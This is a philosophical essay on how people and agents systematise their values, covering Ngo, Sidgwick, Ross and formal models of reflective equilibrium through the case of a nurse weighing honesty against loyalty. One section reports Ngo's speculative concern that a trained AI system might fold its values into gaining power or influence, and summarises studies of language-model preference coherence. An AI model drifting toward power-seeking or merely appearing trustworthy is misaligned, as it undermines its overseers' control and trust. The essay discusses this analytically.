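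Moral theories face the same difficulty. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely agree about what to do, though they start from different principles. Jamie Dreier thinks that the choice between theories that agree in this way matters little. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about reasons should disagree, because a moral theory also has to explain what makes acts right. Their reply seems even stronger for a person's values. Someone who asks what Anna values wants to know why she told the patient, and a list of everything she would do doesn't explain that.

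### Anna's three decisions

Anna's choice to tell the patient fits a simple system of values. She avoids any breach of honesty, whatever else is at stake. Among options that involve no breach, she prefers helping her colleague to doing nothing for him, and doing nothing to harming him. But this system is incomplete without a definition of a breach. At least three definitions are plausible, and they all give the same result for the patient but differ in their results for the reference.

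| What honesty requires of Anna | The error | The reference |
|---|---|---|
| Not misleading her patients | Tell the patient | Write the warm letter |
| Not misleading anyone who relies on her professional word | Tell the patient | Decline to write |
| Telling anyone who relies on her professional word what they need to know | Tell the patient | Mention the error |

Staying silent is a breach in every row, because the patient assumes that the treatment went as planned. The warm letter misleads the other hospital, which is a breach in the second and third rows but not in the first. Declining misleads nobody if the hospital reads nothing into it, but it leaves the hospital without information it needs, which is a breach only in the third row.

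If Anna writes the warm letter, one system can account for both choices only if her commitment is to honesty with patients. On either of the wider versions, the letter would be a lapse or a sign that her values had changed. Other explanations also fit both choices. Perhaps honesty matters to her only when someone might find out, and she thought the patient might but the hospital never would. A case in which a patient could never discover an error would distinguish these explanations, because only the commitment to honesty with patients would lead her to disclose it.

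Alternatively, Anna's weighing relation might not settle how honesty compares with loyalty. Dietrich and List consider a version of the model in which an option is permissible as long as no available option outweighs it. Telling the patient and writing the warm letter could then both be permissible even on the wider versions of honesty, much as Levi treats several options as admissible when an agent has more than one permissible ranking. But staying silent about the error would also be permissible. This system fits more of what Anna might do, so her choices provide less evidence for it.

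The conference doesn't test any of these systems because it involves neither honesty nor loyalty to colleagues, so any choice Anna makes about the birthday is compatible with whatever she did about the patient and the letter. A better test would be a case where a patient is leaving hospital on the evening of the party and only Anna can tell the patient about an error. She would then have to weigh honesty against her commitment to her children.

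So Anna's three decisions can come from one system in Dietrich and List's sense even if the only thing connecting her patients, colleagues, research and children is the weight she gives each. For the system to be coherent, some of her commitments would also have to explain or justify others.

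## How values are systematised, compared with beliefs

Anna's commitments would support one another more if she came to see several of them as cases of one broader value. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how values can change in this way, and compares the process to a kind of belief change that has clear examples in the history of science.

### How beliefs become special cases

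Systematising beliefs, in Ngo's sense, means learning to represent earlier beliefs as examples or special cases of simpler beliefs that apply more widely. For example, Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity, which explains why Newton's laws hold almost exactly where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light. General relativity also corrects Newton's laws elsewhere. It accounts for Mercury's orbit without the extra planet that Le Verrier proposed.

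The theory of evolution did something similar for animal behaviour. Nest-building, migration and courtship displays had looked like separate facts, but biologists could now treat them all as traits that helped animals leave descendants. The theory also changed the beliefs it brought together. Ngo points out that people before Darwin already thought organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed up with theology until Darwin gave it a clearer meaning.

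People systematise beliefs in daily life too. A friend's odd behaviour makes sense once we guess the motive behind it, and we see how the moves in a game are connected once someone explains the rules. Ngo suggests that even forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats is a low-level version of the same process, though he is mainly interested in the more explicit kind.

### How values become special cases

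Ngo uses "value" for a concept that an agent considers desirable in itself, such as happiness, freedom, respect or love. Levi's term "value commitment" is broader and also covers professional rules. An agent systematises its values by learning to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who cares separately about river pollution, logging and whaling may become an environmentalist. A child's desire to win games may grow into an adult's desire to achieve great things, and concern for a few people nearby may widen to include strangers.

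Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people, such as that it is wrong to lie, break promises or neglect one's friends. They then come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and use it to explain those intuitions. Lies and broken promises usually leave people worse off, so the intuitions remain good guides in ordinary cases, much as Newton's laws do for engineers, but they are now secondary to welfare. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

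Henry Sidgwick gave a classic defence of utilitarianism along these lines in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that most people decide what to do by loosely combining different methods, which leaves them with conflicting reasons, and that a moral philosopher should look for a single principle. He also argued that people should stop treating utilitarianism as opposed to intuitionism, the view that we can know some moral principles directly. He thought the principles that really are self-evident are compatible with utilitarianism.

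Hooker (2009), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, notes that Sidgwick's argument from common-sense morality to utilitarianism relies partly on coherence. But he adds that common-sense morality looks more appealing if its principles pick out pro tanto considerations, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed. "Never lie" and "always keep your promises" contradict each other when someone has promised to lie, but "lying counts against an act" is compatible with the rule about promises and with any other pro tanto consideration. Some of the pressure to find a unifying principle may therefore come from wording one's values too strictly.

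### Simplicity against conservatism

When people systematise beliefs, they have to balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo says the balance is between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. An agent who cared only about simplicity might end up with no values at all, since having none is simplest, and one who cared only about conservatism would never systematise anything.

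Anna faces the trade-off for beliefs when she thinks about her colleague's error, one of four on the ward that winter. She has a separate explanation for each. Three happened at the change of shifts, so she could replace those three explanations with the belief that errors happen at handover. The fourth happened in mid-afternoon, when a nurse broke off to answer the phone. Anna can accept that her simple belief fits only three of the errors, add a second cause, or try to find a broader belief that fits all four, such as that errors happen when something interrupts a task. Whichever she picks, the fourth error did happen, and next winter's errors will count for or against her belief.

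She has a similar choice with her value commitments. She might come to see honesty with patients, loyalty to colleagues and care for her children as cases of a broader value, not letting down people who depend on her, which we can call dependability. It explains why the three matter, since patients depend on her for the truth about their treatment, colleagues for help on difficult shifts, and her children for almost everything.

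Dependability also guides Anna where her separate commitments did not. The hospital that asks for a reference depends on what she writes, so she should mention the error. Her patient depends on her for the truth. Her colleague depends on her for support and fair treatment but, as she now sees it, has no similar claim to her silence, so she should tell the patient rather than say nothing. This means giving up part of her loyalty, which she had always taken to include keeping quiet.

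Valuing dependability doesn't fully explain why she values her research. Some people rely on it, such as the volunteers in her studies, but she also wants to solve the problem herself. If another laboratory solved it first, she would be disappointed even though she had let nobody down. She can keep research as a second basic value, stop valuing it for its own sake, or look for a value broad enough to cover it, such as everyone's welfare.

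| What Anna values for its own sake | Guidance on her three decisions | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Her four original commitments | Leaves all three open | Nothing |
| Dependability and her research | Settles the error and the reference, but not the conference | The part of loyalty that required silence |
| Dependability alone | Settles all three | The same part of loyalty, and research for its own sake |
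| Everyone's welfare | Settles all three, if she can estimate the effects | All four as values in themselves, including special concern for her own children |

Utilitarians choose the last row. Ngo thinks they care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, because utilitarianism commits them to many conclusions that conflict with their earlier intuitions. One reader of his post objected to the comparison with relativity, arguing that utilitarianism is more like the theory that the world is an infinitely big jumble of random stuff, which is extremely simple but makes absurd predictions.

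W. D. Ross gave more weight to conservatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes his theory as a pluralistic rival to Kantianism and utilitarianism. The theory bases separate duties on separate relations, such as those between friends, parent and child, or promiser and promisee. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he held that a moral theory should fit the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, even if this makes it less simple. Where those convictions conflict, he would keep the ones that best survive reflection. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) likewise argues that human values seem messy and don't reduce to a simple principle such as valuing things in proportion to pleasure and pain.

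Ross called these convictions the facts that a theory should fit, so for him the trade-off for values looks just like the one for beliefs. Ngo treats an existing value as something the agent wants to keep, whether or not it is evidence of anything. If Anna stops valuing her research for its own sake, then on Ross's view she may have made a mistake about what matters, while on Ngo's she has lost something that her earlier self might have refused to give up.

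### When a broad value narrows

Values can also become more specific. Ngo calls this "value concretization" and sees it as another way of balancing simplicity and conservatism. For example, someone who cares about doing good in general may come to care mainly about one cause, someone who wants a successful career may come to want one particular job, and a general wish for friendship may become devotion to two or three people.

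This can happen when a person's circumstances offer only one way of acting on a broad value. Suppose Anna took up research because she wanted to relieve heart disease, and has worked on a single protein for ten years. Wanting to relieve heart disease would have led her to the same choices as being attached to the protein, so she could have lost the broad value without noticing. She would find out whether she had lost it if she learned that the protein played no part in the disease. She would want to change projects if she still had the broad value, and to carry on if only the narrow one was left.

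A value can narrow without loss. A man who valued friendship only in general would be willing to replace a friend with someone who was equally good company, and most people would doubt that he was a good friend.

The two processes can also work together. Ngo points out that once an agent has brought all but one of its values under a single broad value, the remaining one adds disproportionate complexity, and dropping it would greatly simplify the system. Anna may therefore be more likely to drop her commitment to research once she has unified her other three commitments under dependability. Research needed no special explanation when it was one of four separate concerns, but now it looks like an exception.

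### Morality and taste in food

Ngo thinks the urge to systematise is strongest in morality and weak in most other areas. Few people, for example, look for a principle behind their liking for olives, strong coffee and rhubarb. To illustrate how people systematise their morality, he uses moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to trace moral judgements to five concerns, one of which is care for others and the avoidance of harm. He thinks many Westerners have come to treat the other four as means to preventing harm, and are therefore less likely than other people to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but harms nobody.

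Ngo suggests that morality begins with systematising, when people extend concern for their own welfare to the welfare of others. Wei Dai disagreed in a reply. He thinks children learn concern for others through direct teaching, reinforced by social rewards and punishments, and that people systematise later, when they extend their concern beyond their family or community. Another reader thought the urge to systematise might be typical of modern, educated Westerners, and cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that educated people are more inclined than working-class people to justify moral judgements by appealing to harm. If so, people may have learned to systematise partly from science.

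People also have fewer occasions to systematise their tastes in food. Someone who wonders whether she likes capers can eat one, and the answer affects nobody else. Moral choices usually affect other people, who may ask for reasons, and people often can't try an option first. When food raises moral or religious questions, people readily systematise their views about it. For example, a vegetarian may need to decide whether the reasons for avoiding meat also apply to gelatine or oysters.

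### Ngo's prediction and the choices of language models

Ngo was writing about how the values of trained AI systems might change. He expects training to produce a mixture of values at first, including obedience and honesty but also curiosity, stockpiling resources and appearing trustworthy. He worries that a system might later treat several of these as cases of gaining power or influence. He calls this idea speculative, and thinks AI systems may systematise much less than people do. Researchers have since tested whether the choices of language models fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. A single scale of value fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of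 sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to start work on the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences when choosing which questions to answer. For professional tasks, this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed.

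Other studies found much less coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it after that outcome is improved. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. On average, preference for the outcome rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of the resulting sequences. Larger models did not consistently do better, but letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. Averaging the answers still produced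 a tidy ranking for four models, so a hierarchy found in averages may not exist in the individual choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted a model's choices better than one noisy ordering. Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, promised seven models that good work would bring about an outcome they ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. None of these studies followed a model's values through training, so they do not show whether earlier values became special cases of broader ones, as Ngo predicted.

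### Why systematise at all?

Some people who replied to Ngo asked what would make any agent systematise its values. Thane Ruthenis argued that if an agent values three things for their own sake, discovering a simpler value that would generate all three gives it no reason to switch. It might use the simpler value as a shortcut when time is short, but it would keep checking the results against the original three. Wei Dai asked why someone whose values conflict shouldn't just follow whichever feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Anna could handle the error, the reference and the conference that way, one at a time.

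Ngo's main answer is that unsystematised values leave too many cases undefined. They may not determine what counts as a lie, or what to do when two rules conflict. He gives the example of people who think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks, even though they see no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands. They can decide each case by following the stronger feeling, but their verdicts will be inconsistent.

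Ruthenis replied that people with conflicting rules may hesitate, but they do choose, as if they were adding up how much each rule matters. Ngo answered that this leaves unexplained what determines how much each rule matters. Two rules rarely clash, so ordinary cases do little to settle their relative importance, but small differences in importance decide the cases where they do clash. This seems true of Anna's reference, since how strongly she feels about mentioning the error may depend on whether she happens to be picturing her colleague or his future patients.

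But undefined cases only give Anna a reason to settle what her values require, which she can do without adopting a simpler value. One reader suggested that people could resolve a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, just as chess players learn more exceptions to their early maxims as they improve. Anna could decide that honesty covers references and leave her other commitments as they are. She could also use Levi's theory to choose an admissible option while the conflict is unresolved.

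Dai suggests that people simplify their values so that they can reason about them explicitly. This requires putting the values into words, and human reasoning can handle only a limited amount of detail. Ngo observes that unsystematised values can be slow to apply. He contrasts religious scholars, who endlessly debate how each rule in a sacred text applies to modern life, with utilitarians, who can work out rules of thumb once and rely on them in most cases.

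This explains why a short statement of one's values is useful, but not why it should replace them. Another reader compared such a statement to a map, and predicted that people who follow the map against their actual values will probably feel bad about it. Ruthenis thinks people sometimes lose track of the difference. Someone who likes Bob and Alice may find it convenient to reason about society as if she liked people in general, and after years of this she may really care about people in general. He considers this a kind of forgetting, which an ideal agent would avoid.

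Ngo thinks something more reasonable usually happens, and he and Ruthenis debated it using the example of a gear. Suppose someone wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, then learns that it drives a piston and that its material is gradually being replaced. It becomes unclear what would count as the same gear, but "the gear that drives the piston" is still easy to define, so Ngo thinks the person may come to value that instead. Ruthenis replied that the person has only discovered what they valued all along. Similarly, if Anna decides that her loyalty never really required silence, she may have changed her loyalty or come to understand it better. Ruthenis's objection is weaker if she now understands it better, because she has given up nothing she valued.

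Dai's other explanation is social. Moral philosophers may gain status by proposing theories that are simple and match many intuitions, and in everyday life people compete to show that they hold values their community approves of, which is easier if those values are simple. This could explain why people talk as if their values were more systematic than they are. One reader doubted that many self-described hardcore utilitarians are utilitarians, and suggested that the part of them that talks about ethics often conflicts with the rest. But simple values can also have a social benefit. If Anna's colleagues know what she will do about an error, they can decide what to tell her and when to ask for her help. That gives her a reason to be predictable, though four clear rules might make her as predictable as one general value would.

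Dai also suggested that people carry over their preference for simplicity from beliefs, where it works well, to values, where it may not. People can come to trust a simple theory because it predicts observations that nobody used to construct it. Anna's value of dependability also covers cases she had not considered when she adopted it. But if it implies that she should miss every conference that clashes with a family occasion, no later observation will show that it was right, whereas next winter's errors could show that her belief about the ward was right. She can compare this implication with her other judgements about her research and her children, and decide whether to revise those judgements or the general value.

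## Reflective equilibrium step by step

When Anna compares dependability with her judgements about particular conferences, and revises one to fit the other, she takes a first step in the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person begins with judgements she already accepts and looks for principles that account for them. She then changes some judgements that don't fit, reconsiders the principles, and continues until neither needs further change.

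Nelson Goodman proposed the method in 1955 to justify rules of inference. On his view, a rule and the particular inferences people accept support each other when they fit. John Rawls gave the method its name and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Rawls wanted people to start from "considered judgements", which they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. A verdict Anna reached while her colleague was pleading with her would not qualify.

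Rawls also distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to her initial judgements and makes only minor changes. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. He doubted that anyone could complete the wide version.

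Such descriptions do not specify how to choose between principles, or how good a principle must be before it overturns a judgement. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) answers both questions with a formal model that a computer can run.

### Judgements, theories and three measures

The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about some topic, along with their negations and a record of which sentences imply which. An agent accepts some of these sentences, which are her "commitments" in the model's terminology. Levi uses that word in a different sense, so the accepted sentences are called judgements here.

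The agent also has a theory, which is a set of principles from the same list. The theory's content is everything that its principles imply, including the principles themselves. The theory must be consistent, but the agent's judgements may contradict each other indirectly, as long as she never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of judgements and theory is. *N* is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

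**Account** measures how closely the theory's content matches the judgements. The penalty *d* is 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on. Then

account = 1 − (*d*/*N*)².

**Systematicity** rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. For a theory with *p* principles and *c* sentences in its content,

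systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)².

Any theory with a single principle therefore scores 1, however little it implies.

**Faithfulness** measures how far the agent has kept her initial judgements. If she has dropped or reversed *k* of them,

faithfulness = 1 − (*k*/*N*)².

Adding new judgements does not lower faithfulness. Because the scores use squares, one misfit lowers a score only slightly, and each further misfit lowers it by more than the one before. With seven sentences, losing one initial judgement lowers faithfulness by 1/49, and losing two lowers it by 4/49.

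The overall score is a weighted sum of the three measures, with weights that add up to 1. In the published example it is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Ngo's trade-off between simplicity and conservatism corresponds roughly to the weights on systematicity and faithfulness. Account is the only measure that connects the theory to the judgements.

### Two rules and a stopping point

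The agent starts with her initial judgements and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two rules. First she keeps her judgements fixed and adopts whichever consistent theory gives the highest score. Then she keeps that theory fixed and adopts whichever set of judgements gives the highest score. When several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops when applying both rules changes nothing.

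The process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations. But it may end below the highest possible score, because each rule changes only the theory or only the judgements, so the agent can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once.

Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full" equilibrium for a combination that has the highest possible score given the initial judgements and whose theory implies all of the agent's judgements and nothing else.

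### Removing a contradiction

The published example has seven sentences, s1 to s7. Beisbart and colleagues give them no content, but Anna's situation fits the pattern.

| | Sentence | According to s1 | According to s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Anna should tell anyone who relies on her professional word what they need to know | True | False |
| s2 | Anna should always do what is best for her colleagues | False | True |
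| s3 | Anna should tell patients about her own errors | True | Open |
| s4 | Anna should mention her colleague's error in his reference | True | False |
| s5 | Anna should mention his strengths in the reference | True | True |
| s6 | Anna should say nothing to the patient about his error | False | True |
| s7 | Anna should cover for colleagues who are ill | Open | True |

We can call s1 the candour principle and s2 the colleagues principle. They contradict each other because they disagree about the reference.

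Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from four sets of initial judgements, A to D. In case A, Anna accepts s3, s4 and s5. Candour implies all three, so she adopts it as her theory and accepts everything else it implies.

In case B she also accepts the colleagues principle, which contradicts her judgement that she should mention the error in the reference. She again starts by adopting candour as her theory. It contradicts one of her judgements, s2, which adds a penalty of 1. It implies two things she has no view on, s1 and the negation of s6, which add 0.3 each. The total penalty is 1.6, so the account measure is 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948. Her theory has one principle and she has not yet changed any judgements, so the other two measures are 1. The score is 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 + 0.10, or about 0.982.

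Next she brings her judgements into line with the theory by rejecting the colleagues principle. Account rises to 1, but faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980, because she has reversed one initial judgement. The score rises to about 0.998, and no further change improves it.

| Theory and judgements in case B | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour, with her initial judgements | 0.948 | 1 | 1 | 0.982 |
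| Candour, with judgements that match it | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| The colleagues principle, with judgements that match it | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Anna could also have removed the contradiction by keeping the colleagues principle, as in the last row. But that principle implies only one of her other three judgements, so she would have had to drop s3 and reverse s4. Candour implies all three, and the colleagues principle is the only judgement that conflicts with it.

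The result also depends on the weights. Once Anna has adopted candour and everything it implies, keeping the colleagues principle would lower account by 1/49, and rejecting it would lower faithfulness by 1/49. She rejects it because account has the larger weight. If faithfulness had the larger weight, she would keep it even though her theory contradicts it.

### Two equally good end states

In case C, Anna starts with five particular judgements, s3 to s7, and neither of the two principles. She would mention her colleague's error when writing the reference but would not tell the patient about it. Her judgements are consistent, but no single principle implies them all. The published run goes as follows.

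| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna adopts s2 and s3 as her principles | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts s2 and rejects s1 and s4, to match her theory | 0.987 |
| 3 | She drops s3 as a principle | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops s3 as a judgement | 0.992 |

At step 1 the theory fits her judgements badly, so adding s3 as a second principle is worthwhile to avoid another misfit. After step 2 the fit is perfect and a single misfit would lower the score only slightly, so the simpler theory scores higher.

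At step 1, s1 and s7 would have scored as well as s2 and s3, so the choice between the two pairs is random. Had s1 and s7 been chosen, Anna would have ended up with candour as her only principle, with the same score of 0.992. She would then tell both the patient and the other hospital about the error, instead of hiding it from them. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether the process should follow both branches instead of leaving such ties to chance. For values, Levi's theory suggests that Anna should treat both resulting rankings as permissible until she finds a reason to exclude one.

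Case D is the same as case C, except that Anna thinks she should tell the patient. Candour now implies all her judgements except s7, that she should cover for colleagues who are ill. She can drop s7, which lowers faithfulness; keep it although her theory doesn't explain it, which lowers account; or make it a second principle, which lowers systematicity. Each option lowers its measure by 1/49, so the best option is the one that lowers the measure with the smallest weight. With the published weights that is faithfulness, so she drops s7.

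This result is questionable, because nothing in candour counts against covering for a sick colleague. The model penalises a judgement that the theory leaves open as much as one it contradicts. Ross would probably have given systematicity the smallest weight, and Anna would then keep s7 as a second principle.

### Tests on larger topics

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial judgements about the same seven sentences. It reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs, and three-quarters of those runs ended in a full equilibrium. When they kept the four original cases and varied the weights at random, the corresponding figures were 88% and 65%.

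Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely. They generated 200 random networks of sentences, 20 sets of initial judgements for each size of network, and 36 combinations of weights. Counting negations, the networks had 12 to 18 sentences, and Anna's has 14. They compared the original model with three variants. One replaced the squared penalties with unsquared ones. Another let the agent change her attitude to only one sentence at each step, which is more realistic for people, and the third combined both changes. This made 576,000 set-ups.

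The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* gives the share of distinct end states that had the highest possible score, and *Full RE States* gives the share that were full equilibria.

| Version of the model | Highest possible score | Full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 9% |
| Unsquared penalties | 73% | 24% |
| One change at a time | 33% | 5% |
| Unsquared penalties, one change at a time | 45% | 20% |

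Full equilibria were a small share of outcomes in every version, and the share fell as the networks grew. Counting every run separately raises the share for the last version to 48%, because many runs ended in the same few full equilibria.

The shares are low partly because Freivogel and Cacean averaged over very different weights, including some that strongly favoured faithfulness. With unsquared penalties, every state with the highest possible score was a full equilibrium whenever account had a larger weight than faithfulness. They also argue that a low share can be a strength, since it may not be desirable for every set of opinions to end in full equilibrium. They conclude that the results depend too much on the set-up to support a general verdict on any version.

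Real topics are also much larger than these. One reconstruction of an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson on trolley cases uses 25 sentences, not counting negations. An agent can accept, reject or have no view on each, so there are 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible sets of judgements. No one could compare them all at every step, so the version that makes one change at a time is closer to what Anna could do. That version reached the highest possible score least often.

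### Whether different people converge

Further simulations with the original model tested whether agents with different initial judgements reach the same equilibrium. They used 13,000 random networks of seven sentences, two random sets of initial judgements for each network, and weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. In 2,444 networks, each of the two agents had a single full equilibrium, and they shared the same one in 27% of these networks.

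Agents who did not reach the same equilibrium often still moved closer together. Only 7% of the pairs had initial judgements that were consistent with each other, but 31% of the pairs of equilibria they reached were consistent with each other. Systematicity probably explains much of this increase, because it leads agents with different judgements towards the same few economical theories.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) were less optimistic. In their model, agents consider cases one by one, as people do with thought experiments. A case is a series of yes-or-no answers, and a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance for differences from it. For Anna, the questions might be whether an error harmed the patient, whether it could happen again, whether the patient has asked about it, and whether treatment must change. If all four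 answers are yes in her central case and her tolerance is a quarter, her principle covers that case and the four that differ from it in one answer.

The agent has intuitions that she should accept or reject some cases. If an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, move the central case or change the tolerance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but ten agents who started with different principles usually reached close to ten different equilibria.

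Agents were much more likely to converge if they started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in similar ways and agreed on which features of a case mattered most. But convergence was still not certain, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common. Agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another choice to make.

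The two models differ on this point partly because they handle conflicts differently. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, the scores determine every choice except when there is a tie, so two agents who start with the same judgements and weights can diverge only by chance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have several acceptable responses to each conflict and can't reconsider cases they have already classified, so early choices restrict later ones. People can reconsider. They can also talk to one another, which neither model includes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through such interaction, for example when judges follow precedent.

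### Is the method too conservative?

Critics such as Peter Singer, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that the method preserves too much of what people already believe. Someone who starts from prejudices may only make them more consistent. Kelly and McGrath point out that even the judgement that one ought to kill at random could count as a considered judgement in Rawls's sense, since his conditions concern how a person makes a judgement, not its content.

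Defenders reply that the method allows radical revision. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points" and said a person's sense of justice might change radically. In the formal model, how much an agent revises depends on the weights. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model in 11,250 set-ups with two deliberately conservative procedures. One found a minimal set of principles behind the initial judgements and accepted exactly what those principles implied. The other kept the initial judgements if they were consistent, and otherwise dropped one at random. The model did better than these procedures with some weights and worse with others. It generally did well when account and systematicity had large weights, and Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative.

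This reply answers the charge that the method always preserves people's starting points, but it raises the question of which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues mention three possibilities: the method itself could require particular weights, the weights could depend on the topic, or each agent could choose her own. They acknowledge that the last option makes the method seem arbitrary. Anna would find her choice of these weights as hard to justify as exact weights for honesty and loyalty.

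No choice of weights helps someone whose initial judgements are bad but already fit together. Suppose Anna had started by accepting the colleagues principle and everything it implies. With that principle as her theory, all three measures would equal 1, so she would have the highest possible score under any weights. She would go on hiding her colleague's error from the patient.

To change her mind, she would need something from outside this set of judgements, and the wide version of the method is meant to provide it. Singer argues, for instance, that people object to pushing someone in front of a trolley because humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters. Defenders of the method reply that a person can include this theory in her reflection and revise her judgement accordingly. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, generalise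 this reply. They think theories about when intuition, memory or perception is reliable should help determine which judgements a person rejects.

Anna could likewise ask whether her loyalty reflects anything more than the habits of the wards where she trained. But a thorough enough fanatic might also have background theories that support his judgements. The encyclopedia entry compares him to a scientist with a fixed belief in creationism, whose conclusions are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but it implies that following the method does not guarantee a reasonable result.

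### Does the method permit almost anything?

A second group of critics thinks the method is too permissive. If people can reach conflicting equilibria from different starting points, it may seem that they can justify any view by starting in the right place.

The simulations support only part of this objection. In another set of runs with the original model, agents started from every possible set of judgements about seven sentences, in each of 30 random networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. The process therefore excludes most combinations of judgements. However, in all 30 networks, every sentence belonged to at least one full equilibrium and its negation belonged to another, so an agent with suitable initial judgements could reach any single judgement.

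The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we need not regard everyone who reaches an equilibrium as justified. If Anna and her colleague reach different results, they can look for where they diverged. They may have started from different judgements, considered different principles, or resolved a conflict differently, and either may then see a mistake. If neither does, Scanlon accepts that both views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism, which does not imply that every view is as good as any other.

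Other critics say that the wide version is close to empty, because it can absorb any argument or method that its opponents propose. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance, or excluding any class from the start. Beisbart and Brun note that it does not allow any belief to be exempt from revision. They add that we should not expect a general theory of justification to settle which moral intuitions to trust.

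The permissiveness objection is strongest when the method is supposed to discover moral truths, since conflicting equilibria cannot both be correct. It matters less if Anna and her colleague organise their own values differently. But Anna could reach more than one equilibrium by herself, as in case C, and so could 23% of the simulated starting points that led to a full equilibrium. She might choose between candour and the colleagues principle by asking which of her initial judgements she would be least willing to give up. The model cannot represent this because it treats all her initial judgements as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say that giving some of them more weight would be straightforward.

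## Whether a more unified set of values is more rational

The formal model of reflective equilibrium gives Anna a higher score for having fewer principles, but it does not explain why fewer would be better. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to explain this in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and the article "Internal Reasons" (1995). He argued that unity makes desires more rational, as it does beliefs, and built an account of morality on this claim. Thirty years later he concluded that part of the account had failed.

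### Smith's argument

Smith started from Bernard Williams's account of reasons. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something she cares about, once she has corrected her false beliefs and thought the matter through. A man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, even though he wants to. Thinking the matter through can include imagining the options vividly or working out how to fit two aims into one day.

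Smith thought that good deliberation also includes trying to make one's desires systematically justifiable. He was concerned with underived desires, those a person has not derived from any more general desire. Overton's (1996) review of "Internal Reasons" quotes the main steps, which are roughly as follows.

1. A general belief that explains a person's specific beliefs makes the whole set more coherent and unified, and therefore more rational.
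2. A general desire can likewise justify and explain specific desires.
3. Adding such a desire can therefore make a set of desires more coherent and unified.
4. Coherence and unity are part of what makes a set of desires rational, just as they are for beliefs.
5. The set that includes the general desire is therefore more rational, and the person should acquire that desire.

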